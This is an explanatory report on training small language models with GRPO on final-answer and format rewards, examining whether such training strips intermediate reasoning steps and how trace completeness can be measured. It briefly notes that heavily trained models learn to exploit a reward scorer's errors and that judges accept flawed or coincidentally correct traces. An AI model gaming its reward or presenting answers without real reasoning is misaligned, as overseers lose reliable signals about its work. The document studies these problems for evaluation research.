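# Final-answer rewards and intermediate reasoning in small language models

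## How are small models trained on final-answer rewards?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. A small language model has few enough parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to run on ordinary hardware. Given a mathematics problem, it usually writes out its working, called a trace, and then an answer. Since early 2025, many developers have trained small models on mathematics using reinforcement learning in which a program checks only the final answer and the layout of the response. This usually improves accuracy, but its effect on the steps in the trace is much less clear.

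Researchers do not agree on the size at which a model stops being small. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one user, which as of 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar definition. Other papers set a parameter limit, such as 3 billion in *Less Is More* (2026), which is about running models inside a phone app, or about 20 billion in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. The experiments on reasoning steps mostly use models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so "small" here means up to about 8 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) estimates that model weights at 16-bit precision take up about 1 GB at the bottom of this range and about 16 GB at the top, before counting working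 memory.

### Imitation and reinforcement

In one primary school problem, a teacher has three boxes of 12 pencils, gives 6 pencils away and shares the rest equally among 5 children. How many pencils does each child get? The full solution is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30, then 30 ÷ 5 = 6. The results 36 and 30 are necessary steps, meaning the answer does not follow from the question without them.

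One way to teach a model such problems is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate written solutions. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the quantity that SFT maximises as

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the example solution, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token of that solution. Every token counts equally. If the example solution contains 36 and 30, SFT raises the probability of writing 36 and 30 just as directly as it raises the probability of the final 6.

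Reinforcement learning needs no example solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can compute the reward, either by comparing a number with the known answer or by running code against tests.

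Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, use one formula for both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, in which each token's log-probability moves up or down in proportion to a weight. In SFT, the text comes from a dataset and the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text and the weight depends on the reward, so it can be negative. SFT can therefore teach a model to write a reasoning step that it would never have written unprompted. Reinforcement learning acts only on text the model has already sampled, and it makes an attempt with no steps more likely if that attempt scores well.

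The reward usually has two parts. The final-answer reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The format reward depends only on whether the model puts its reasoning and answer in the required layout, typically between opening and closing tags. Unlike a process reward, neither part depends on the content of the reasoning steps.

### One update, step by step

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced. At the start of an update, the model samples a group of responses, called rollouts, to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ. Suppose it writes four responses to the pencil problem, and a checker awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

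| Rollout | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30. 30 ÷ 5 = 6. | 6 | 1 | +1 |
| B, abridged | Shared among 5 children, that is 6 each. | 6 | 1 | +1 |
| C, wrong | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2. | 7.2 | 0 | −1 |
| D, wrong | Shared among 5 children, that is 5 each. | 5 | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds the advantage, which expresses how much better or worse a rollout scored than its group:

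$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the $G$ rollouts in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. The mean of 1, 1, 0, 0 is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the correct answers get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get −1. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87. Nothing below depends on the choice.)

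A and B get the same credit because the reward depends only on the final number, and both traces end in 6. The update therefore makes both more likely, without favoring B. If training does move a model from solutions like A towards solutions like B, some other factor must cause the shift.

GRPO then gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In C, the first step, 3 × 12 = 36, is right, and the mistake comes later, when C leaves out the 6 pencils given away. The update makes the correct step less likely along with the mistake. In *GRAIL*, Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) object that flawed steps and filler words get updates as strong as those for valid inferences. Over many groups, a sound step should still be reinforced on balance if writing it raises the chance of a correct answer, but that is a statistical tendency, and the signal for any one step is weak.

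A group gives no signal when all its rollouts earn the same reward. If all four rollouts end in the correct answer, 6, each earns a reward of 1, which is also the group mean. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that the normalisation then produces no useful advantage. This holds even if two of the four rollouts skip every step. The final-answer reward therefore can neither reinforce nor discourage the steps on a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

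### The objective

The remaining parts of GRPO limit how far one update can move the model. Shao and colleagues' objective, which training maximises, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}},\qquad D_{i,t}=u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}$$

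The symbols are:

- $\mathbb{E}$, the average over questions and over the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
- $S_i$, the contribution of the $i$-th rollout; $L_i$, the length of that rollout in tokens; and $t$, the position of a token in it.
- $\pi_\theta$, the model now in training; $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of it that wrote the rollouts; and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a reference copy, usually the model from before the training began.
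- $p_\theta$, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, the probabilities that these three models give to token $t$ of rollout $i$, given the question and the tokens before it.
- $\rho_{i,t}$, the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability when the model sampled it.
- $A_i$, the advantage from the table, with no index $t$ because it is the same for every token.
- $\varepsilon$, the clipping width, and $\beta$, the strength of the penalty $D_{i,t}$.

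Suppose the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token from rollout A has advantage +1. As the token's probability rises, the minimum rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the minimum equals the clipped term, which stays at 1.2, so raising the probability further has no benefit. For a token from C, with advantage −1, lowering the probability has no further benefit once the ratio falls to 0.8. The penalty $D_{i,t}$ discourages the model from drifting away from the reference copy. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is zero when the two give a token the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart.

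In practice, the KL term and the clip often have no effect. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source implementation, gives a default $\beta$ of zero and describes omitting the KL term as common practice. The implementation also makes one update per batch by default, so $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model at the time of the update, the ratio is 1, and the clip never acts. The update then reduces to the basic rule of raising each token's log-probability in proportion to its rollout's advantage. The implementation also drops the factor $1/L_i$, because dividing by response length biases the length of the responses the model learns to write.

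### Why a format reward changes so little

Suppose the developer now adds a point for correct layout, and all four rollouts earn it. The rewards become 2, 2, 1, 1. The mean rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation stays at 0.5, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1, −1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026), a study from NVIDIA, shows the same effect in groups of two. Developers usually add up the separate rewards and normalise the total, so the totals (0, 1) and (1, 2) yield identical advantages.

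The general statement is that normalised advantages do not change when every reward in the group goes up by the same constant, or when all of them grow by the same positive factor. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) contains a short proof, and names binary accuracy plus a format reward that is constant across the group as the main case it covers. (Implementations often add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages then change very slightly in size, never in sign or order.)

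A format reward affects the update only while rollouts differ in whether they earn it, but during that phase its effect can be large. If A leaves out the tags and the other three include them, the rewards are 1, 2, 1, 1, and the advantages are about −0.58 for A, +1.73 for B, and −0.58 for each of the wrong answers. A complete and correct solution with a missing tag is therefore pushed down as much as a wrong one. This phase tends to be short. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers of Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open training project, found that the format reward typically reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. After that it is constant, and the final answer alone sets the direction of the update.

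### Where the recipe came from

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, published GRPO in February 2024 as a variant of an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a response will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. When they used GRPO to train a model of 7 billion parameters with 64 rollouts per question, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. This model counts as small by this report's definition, but its training was not yet RLVR because another trained model scored the responses.

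The rule-based version became well known with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which applied GRPO to a model of 671 billion parameters. A program checked the answers, the accuracy and format rewards had equal weight, and each question got 16 rollouts. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided trained reward models, including ones that score individual steps, because a model under heavy training learns to exploit the scorer's errors. These reasons concerned a very large model and may not carry over to one a hundred or a thousand times smaller, which may have fewer useful reasoning patterns for unconstrained training to draw out.

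Training on final-answer rewards spread to small models within months, mostly because it was cheap. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 problems with accuracy and format rewards. The training took under a day on four graphics processors and cost about $42. The model's score on the AMC 2023 competition rose from 63% to 80% within 100 steps, but after 150 to 200 steps the score began to fall and the outputs started to mix languages.

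### Small models in 2026

By late 2026, rewarding both formatting and correctness was routine enough that *G3PO* (2026) treats it as the standard use of GRPO. Hugging Face's introductory example trains a 0.5-billion-parameter model with only an accuracy reward, which takes about a day on eight GPUs.

Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, give a more detailed picture of current practice. They trained three models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on a single machine, with groups of 4 to 16 rollouts, a clipping width of 0.2 and a small KL penalty (0.003 to 0.005). To save memory they used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Their reward for grade-school mathematics has six parts:

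- 2.0 for a correct final answer
- 0.5 for having all the required tags and sections
- 0.5 for containing a numeric answer
- 0.5 for following the expected structure
- 0.1 for a reasoning block that is not empty
- 0.1 for an answer block that is not empty

Only the fifth item concerns the reasoning, and a single sentence earns the same credit as a full derivation. If all four pencil rollouts follow the layout, A and B score 3.7 each and C and D score 1.7 each, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1, −1.

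This training worked fairly well on mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals on problem sets outside the training data, and the trained models did better in 58 of 72 comparisons. The training transferred much less well to other tasks, with gains in 28 of 72 comparisons on multiple-choice questions and 17 of 36 on programming. These figures count correct final answers or working code, so they don't measure how complete the traces are.

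Rewarding only exactly correct final answers may not be the best way to get them from a very small model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model that could call a search tool. It compares an all-or-nothing reward for an exact match with two rewards that gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the right one. At the point of comparison, the average share of exactly correct answers had risen from 9% to between 27% and 31%. The all-or-nothing reward did worst in every run, even on exact matches. This is thin evidence, from one model, one training set and three random seeds. The cause is unproved, but a plausible one is that a weak model often gets every rollout in a group wrong, and partial credit restores some differences in reward for GRPO to learn from.

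## Where does the claimed trade-off come from?

The claim that small models trade completeness for accuracy comes from an appendix to *From Chains to Graphs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about teaching language models to write their reasoning as a graph. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a round of GRPO with a format reward and a final-answer reward. Its average accuracy rose, but they noticed that its traces had become "overly concise, occasionally omitting intermediate reasoning steps". From this they inferred "an inherent trade-off between answer accuracy and reasoning completeness" in small models. The omissions may well be real, but the experiment is weak evidence for a trade-off and almost no evidence that the trade-off is inherent.

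### Teaching a model to write graphs

An ordinary trace is a linear sequence of sentences. In Chen and colleagues' format, the model instead lists links of the form "node A leads to node B", so one fact can support several later steps and several facts can support one conclusion. The model then writes the answer in separate tags.

The training examples came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from civil service and other exams. For each question, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, write candidate graphs and then merge three of them into one. They kept a merged graph only if it ended in the correct answer. After cleaning, they had 9,869 examples from 12,547 questions. This filter is a weak test of the steps because both prompts gave GPT-4o the correct answer.

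The first training stage, SFT on these graphs, helped a 70-billion-parameter model a lot but left the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy roughly unchanged. Chen and colleagues suspected that the intermediate steps were diluting the training signal on the final answer, so they added a GRPO stage to shift weight from the steps to the answer. In a response with a dozen links and a one-letter answer, nearly all the tokens that SFT trains on belong to the graph.

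The format reward required the output to match the template exactly, and the final-answer reward required the answer to match the label. As in the pencil problem, an abridged graph receives the same reward as a full one if it ends in the right letter. Training ran for at most 6,000 steps, with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Chen and colleagues do not give the number of rollouts per question, the strength of any KL penalty or the relative weight of the two rewards.

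### Where accuracy rose

Chen and colleagues tested the model on LogiQA and four other question sets. The four are AIW (short puzzles about family relationships), AR-LSAT (logic games from the American law school admission test), MedQA (medical licensing questions), and MathQA (math word problems). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test set | Questions | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO | Change from GRPO |
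|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 1,572 | 49.17 | 42.05 | 56.68 | +14.63 |
| AIW | 200 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | +3.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 26.96 | 24.68 | 24.35 | −0.33 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 55.22 | 60.36 | 59.47 | −0.89 |
| MathQA | 2,985 | 29.39 | 35.03 | 36.25 | +1.22 |
| Average | | 33.15 | 32.92 | 36.45 | +3.53 |

GRPO added 14.63 points on LogiQA, the source of the training examples, and very little elsewhere. LogiQA accounts for 83% of the rise in the average across the five sets, and the mean change on the other four is 0.75 points. The rise on AIW is 6 questions out of 200, and the fall on AR-LSAT is about one question out of 230. The changes on MedQA and MathQA are no larger than the standard error of the difference between two such scores (about 1.9 and 1.2 points, if the scores are independent).

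The LogiQA gain is about eight standard errors, so the choice of test questions can't explain it. But nearly half of it, 7.12 points, only recovers what the model had lost during SFT. The net gain over the base model is 7.51 points.

This matters for the trade-off because if shorter traces improved accuracy in general, they should have improved it on the other test sets too. Chen and colleagues do not say on which test set they saw steps go missing. Accuracy fell slightly on MedQA, so if the steps went missing there, the model lost them without becoming more accurate.

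### A baseline without reasoning

The base model's scores are also hard to compare with the others. Chen and colleagues asked untrained models only for an answer in tags, but asked their own models for step-by-step thinking and a graph. Comparing the base model with the final one therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of writing any reasoning at all.

On mathematics the second effect is very large. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compares direct answers with written reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, with no extra training. Average accuracy on mathematical tasks was 16.0% for direct answers and 47.8% with reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports an average gain of 23 points for the same model over 25 tasks, and a jump from 9% to 85% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. So the rise from 29.39% to 36.25% on MathQA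 is poor evidence that training improved the model's mathematics. Asking the untrained model to show its working might have done as much or more. (There are other signs that the MathQA baselines are off. In Chen and colleagues' results GPT-5.1 scores 39.09%, about half as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and weaker model.)

Written reasoning has a smaller effect on logic questions, and it can raise or lower scores. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 53.9% to 59.0% on the LSAT's logical reasoning questions, which resemble LogiQA. It lowered the score from 26.1% to 20.4% on the analytical questions, the type used in AR-LSAT. Some of the 7.51-point net gain on LogiQA could therefore come from the prompt, and the 2.61-point fall on AR-LSAT may have nothing to do with training.

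Comparing the model after SFT with the model after GRPO is fairer, since both wrote graphs. Only this comparison could show a loss of steps, because the base model, as prompted, wrote no steps.

### How many steps went missing?

Chen and colleagues report no step counts before and after GRPO, no completeness score and no omission rate, so "occasionally" could mean one trace in five or one in a hundred. They also show no traces from the model after GRPO.

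Even one such trace would help, because a shorter graph is not necessarily less complete. In their case study of graph reasoning, Alice has 4 brothers and 3 sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. The model's graph has eight links. The first goes from "Alice exists" to a reminder to consider her family, and another branch notes the number of brothers and then stops. The only necessary intermediate result is that each brother has Alice as a sister, in addition to her 3 sisters. A model could cut the graph to two or three links and keep that result, losing nothing it needed. Or it could go straight from 3 sisters to the answer 4, which would also look concise but would be incomplete, because it skips the step that makes the puzzle hard. Chen and colleagues' wording suggests that they saw at least some cases of the second kind, but readers have no way to check.

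The prompts also favored short traces. Chen and colleagues told the model to keep its reasoning concise, "just enough to justify your answer", and their GPT-4o prompt limited candidate graphs to 3 to 5 key steps plus a conclusion. The merged graphs used to train the small model were longer, and the three printed examples have about a dozen links or more. A model whose graphs got shorter during GRPO was therefore following its written instructions more closely and its training examples less closely. That may be a coincidence, since neither reward depended on length. Still, an experiment testing whether GRPO removes steps shouldn't also prompt the model to be brief.

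### One run of one model

Chen and colleagues call this model Llama 3.3 8B in the text and Llama 3.1 8B in the table. Both models exist, but Llama 3.1 is much more likely. Meta's *Fine-tuning and evaluation (Preview)* describes a service that trains Llama 3.3 8B on example prompts and responses, and does not mention reinforcement learning. The weights became available for other uses only in December 2025, when a developer extracted them from that service, as the developer explains on Hugging Face's *Llama 3.3 8B Instruct* page. *From Chains to Graphs* appeared the next month, in January 2026. The base scores also match those in Chen and colleagues' main results for Llama 3.1 8B.

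A bigger problem is that they report a single training run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and the variation was largest on competition sets of 30 or 40 questions. This noise should be much smaller on LogiQA, which has 1,572 questions.

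Results also vary between training runs. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model three times on each of three sets of counting problems. On 300 test questions, the standard deviation across repeated runs ranged from 0.5 to 3.9 points. The 14.63-point gain on LogiQA is much larger than that, so it would probably appear again if the training were repeated. It is unclear whether the traces would get shorter again, because a single run can't show how much their content varies.

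### What "inherent" would require

Chen and colleagues' observation shows that a small model can gain accuracy on one kind of question during GRPO while some of its traces, in its developers' judgment, lose steps. Calling this a trade-off makes the stronger claim that keeping the steps would have reduced accuracy. In the pencil problem, a model that always wrote the full solution would be just as accurate as one that always wrote the abridged version, as long as both ended in 6. To show a trade-off, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of pressure to keep the steps, and find that accuracy falls as completeness rises.

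The SFT results offer some support for the idea. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned to write full graphs, its LogiQA score fell by 7.12 points. After GRPO training, which did not reward the content of the graphs, the score rose above its original level. Perhaps a small model makes more mistakes when it has to write a long graph and does better when it can skip parts. But the SFT model also beat the base model by more than 5 points on both MedQA and MathQA, though the base model wrote no reasoning. GRPO could also have improved the LogiQA answers for reasons unrelated to the missing steps. One check would be to make the GRPO model write complete graphs and see whether its accuracy drops.

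An inherent trade-off would persist across different rewards, prompts and training examples, and in more than one small model. If it is specific to small models, larger models given the same training should not show it. Chen and colleagues did not apply GRPO to their 70-billion-parameter model, so they lack this comparison. They also tried only one combination of rewards, so they cannot separate the effects of the final-answer reward, the format reward and the additional training.

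Chaudhry's experiment addressed a different question, but its design is a good model for separating these effects. The main runs rewarded only correct answers. Two control runs used the same problems and settings with different rewards. One rewarded any response that stated a final answer within the length limit, right or wrong, and the other gave rewards at random. Accuracy started at 67.3%. In runs with the same seed, it rose to 78.7% with the correctness reward and fell to 63.7% with the format reward and 47.7% with random rewards. Each control was a single run, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the gain came from rewarding correctness. Adding a completeness score to this design would show which part of the training, if any, removes steps.

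Chaudhry's traces also got longer, whereas Chen and colleagues' got shorter. On the mixed-difficulty problems, the share of traces that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens rose from 4.3% to 8.7%, while average accuracy rose to 78.8%. Longer traces aren't necessarily more complete, and Chaudhry did not score the steps. But the result shows that a small model can become more accurate under a final-answer reward without writing shorter traces.

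## How can completeness be measured against accuracy?

A trace's completeness is the share of the necessary steps it states. To measure it, researchers have to distinguish it from length, validity (whether each stated step follows from the question and the earlier steps) and coherence (whether the steps fit together, with correct arithmetic and no contradictions). The table scores four traces for the pencil problem, whose necessary steps are 36 and 30. All four end in the correct answer, 6.

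| Trace | Text | Steps | Necessary steps stated | Valid steps | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30. 30 ÷ 5 = 6. | 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Abridged | Shared among 5 children, that is 6 each. | 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1, with a jump | Yes |
| Padded | There are 3 boxes. There are 5 children. 3 × 12 = 36. Check: 36 ÷ 3 = 12. 36 − 6 = 30. 30 ÷ 5 = 6. | 6 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | Yes |
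| Wrong but tidy | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 ÷ 6 = 6. | 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Yes |

The padded trace is twice as long as the full one but no more complete. The tidy trace divides by 6, the number of pencils given away, instead of 5, the number of children. It reaches the right answer by coincidence. Its arithmetic is correct and its second line uses the result of the first, so someone who hadn't seen the question would find nothing wrong.

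Whether the abridged trace is valid depends on the definition of validity. Its one step follows from the question, but only through two steps that it leaves out. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) uses a program to check logic proofs written by language models. It distinguishes steps that apply a single rule from valid steps that skip intermediate ones, and it has a "skip" score that accepts the skipping steps. Under a score like that, a model could start skipping steps without lowering its measured validity.

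### Matching steps to a reference solution

The most direct method is to list the necessary steps in advance and count how many appear in the trace. Li, Chang and Wu (2025), in *THINK-Bench*, did this for 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, write out solutions, and took from these the key steps that a correct solution cannot omit, about 10 per question. Claude then compared each tested model's trace with the list. The two scores are

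$$\text{Recall}=\frac{|S_{\text{covered}}|}{|S|},\qquad \text{Precision}=\frac{|R_{\text{match}}|}{|R|}$$

where $S$ is the set of key steps, $S_{\text{covered}}$ is the part of it that the trace states, $R$ is the set of steps in the trace, and $R_{\text{match}}$ is the part of it that matches a key step. Recall is completeness in the sense used here. Precision falls whenever a trace contains steps that match nothing on the list, whether they are wrong, redundant or just different. If the list holds the three equations of the full pencil solution, the padded trace has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, though all six of its steps are true.

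The same ratio has several names. Li and colleagues based their scheme on *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) computes a "Reasoning Recall" against the reasons clinicians gave in published case reports. It leaves out precision because a case report may not list every good reason. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) uses a completeness score for programming, which gives 0.8 to a trace that addresses four of a task's five requirements.

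In Li and colleagues' results, the length of a trace is a poor guide to its completeness. DeepSeek-R1 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it wrote traces of almost the same average length, 3,795 and 3,734 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 covered 81% of the key steps and the smaller model 47%. Claude also covered 81%, in only 943 tokens, although its score may be inflated because Claude wrote the reference solutions and did the matching.

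A reference list can penalise a good solution that takes another route. A model could solve the pencil problem by taking 2 pencils out of each box: 12 − 2 = 10, then 3 × 10 = 30, then 30 ÷ 5 = 6. This trace is complete and valid, but it would score 1 of 2 because it never states 36, which is a necessary step only on the usual route. Li and colleagues tried to include all reasonable routes in their lists. This helps, but a model can still find one that nobody listed. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics, avoids the problem by grading each step of the model's own derivation, with 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for the right idea with a slip and 0 for a wrong or irrelevant step. However, a step the model left out gets no grade, so the score drops only if the gap makes a later step look wrong.

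The size of a step is also a matter of judgment. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), human graders of physics olympiad solutions did not deduct points for a missing step if an expert could easily fill it in, a criterion the paper calls "a bit subjective". Even the abridged pencil trace might pass by that standard, since any adult can fill in both missing steps, though a child learning arithmetic would need them. There may be no correct step size, but a comparison of traces before and after training has to use the same one for both.

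Step matching also can't detect work that the model does without writing it down. If 30 is missing from a trace, the model may have computed it silently or guessed the 6. Completeness describes only what the text contains, while causal importance (CIR) concerns how the model uses that text and sufficiency (SR) concerns how a reader uses it.

### Counting steps

Comparing only the number of steps takes less work. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems and measured "chain length deviation", the number of steps in a trace minus the number in the reference solution. They read a positive deviation as a sign of unnecessary steps and a negative one as a sign of skipped steps. For the pencil traces, the deviation is 0 for the full trace, −2 for the abridged one, +3 for the padded one and −1 for the tidy one.

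This method can easily miss omitted steps. The trace "There are 3 boxes. There are 5 children. Each child gets 6" has a deviation of 0 but states neither necessary step. Padding can also hide omissions in the average. Palandye and colleagues found a positive average deviation for every model they measured, including one whose traces they described as sometimes leaving out key logical transitions.

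They also report a "process step ratio", the share of a trace's own steps that match a calculation in the reference solution. This measures precision, so omitting a step doesn't in itself lower it. A trace that states one matching calculation, such as 3 × 12 = 36, and then skips to the answer scores 100%.

Some older methods detect padding better. *ReCEval* (2023) scores each step for correctness and, separately, for how much it contributes to the answer, and *PRMBench* (2025) has separate scores for validity and redundancy. Either could mark down the check "36 ÷ 3 = 12" in the padded trace. But both score only the steps that appear in a trace, so neither measures completeness, which depends on whether any steps are missing.

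### Asking another model to judge

A large language model can evaluate a trace in free-form prose, accept an unusual route and classify errors, all without a reference list. Palandye and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the errors on a 45-question sample into incorrect derivations, calculator errors, missing steps, contradictions and formatting problems. The "missing step" category comes closest to measuring incompleteness.

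In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had human annotators study correct answers with flawed reasoning, and sorted the flaws into six categories. Two of them fit the pencil traces. The abridged trace has a Miracle Step, a correct result that appears without a derivation, and the tidy trace is a Numerical Coincidence. The other four are generalising from a few examples, making unproved assumptions, ignoring conditions (such as dividing by $x$ without checking that it is not zero) and making errors that happen not to affect the answer. Most of these are failures of validity, which a trace can have even if it states every result on a reference list.

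Mang and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, as an automatic judge. It reached an F1 score of 0.90 against the experts' labels. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that get flagged, and its maximum is 1. A 4-billion-parameter judge with the same list of categories in its prompt reached only about 0.55.

### Counting only answers with approved traces

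Researchers often combine a judge's verdict with accuracy in a single score. The usual starting point is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ sampled responses has the correct answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if the answer is correct and a judge approves the trace ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Suppose a model writes $G$ responses to a question, $C$ of them have the correct answer, and $D$ of those also have an approved trace. Then

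$$\text{Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}},\qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that $K$ responses drawn from the $G$ contain no success. Wen and colleagues also report $D/C$, the share of correct answers that have an approved trace. Their judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that checks each trace several times. They give results for three approval rules: at least one check approves the trace, a majority do, or all do.

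Of the four rollouts in the GRPO example, A was full, B was abridged, and C and D had wrong answers. Two of the four answers are correct, and if the judge rejects B, only one of those two has an approved trace.

| | Pass@K | CoT-Pass@K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| K = 2 | 83% | 50% | 33 points |
| K = 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The traces are the same in every row, and $D/C$ is 50% throughout. The gap first grows with $K$ and then vanishes, because one approved trace is enough to count the question as solved. CoT-Pass@K at a large $K$ therefore shows whether the model can ever write a good solution, but it is a poor measure of how complete its solutions usually are. $D/C$ or the result at $K=1$ is more useful for that.

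Mang and colleagues' Verified Pass@N follows the same rule, with $N$ in place of $K$ and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Neither score measures completeness separately from accuracy. Wen and colleagues require a trace to be both accurate and complete, so a rejected trace could have a missing step or a wrong one. Palandye and colleagues also report "CoT-Pass@1" figures, but these are final-answer accuracy, with no check of the trace.

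Both scores depend on the judge's accuracy. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and tested three judges on them. Wen and colleagues used one of these judges, R1-distill. The figures are the percentages of solutions each judge accepted.

| Edit to the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
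| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One wrong number in the middle of the trace | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the trace deleted | about 85 | about 92 | about 87 |
| Wrong final answer, trace unchanged | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout the trace | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of the trace had no measurable effect on any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions whose final answer disagreed with the trace, but rejected fewer when the same wrong number was carried through the trace to the final answer. They seem to have checked mainly whether the trace and the answer agreed. R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

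The deletion test comes closest to measuring completeness, and its result casts doubt on any study that relies on such judges to detect missing steps. The test is rough, though, because the solutions came from models that write long traces and often recheck their work after reaching the answer. Li and colleagues found that about half of DeepSeek-R1's tokens came after the first correct answer. The deleted last quarter may often have contained nothing necessary, in which case accepting the shortened trace was reasonable. Taşaltı and colleagues also did not check by hand whether each wrong number affected the steps after it.

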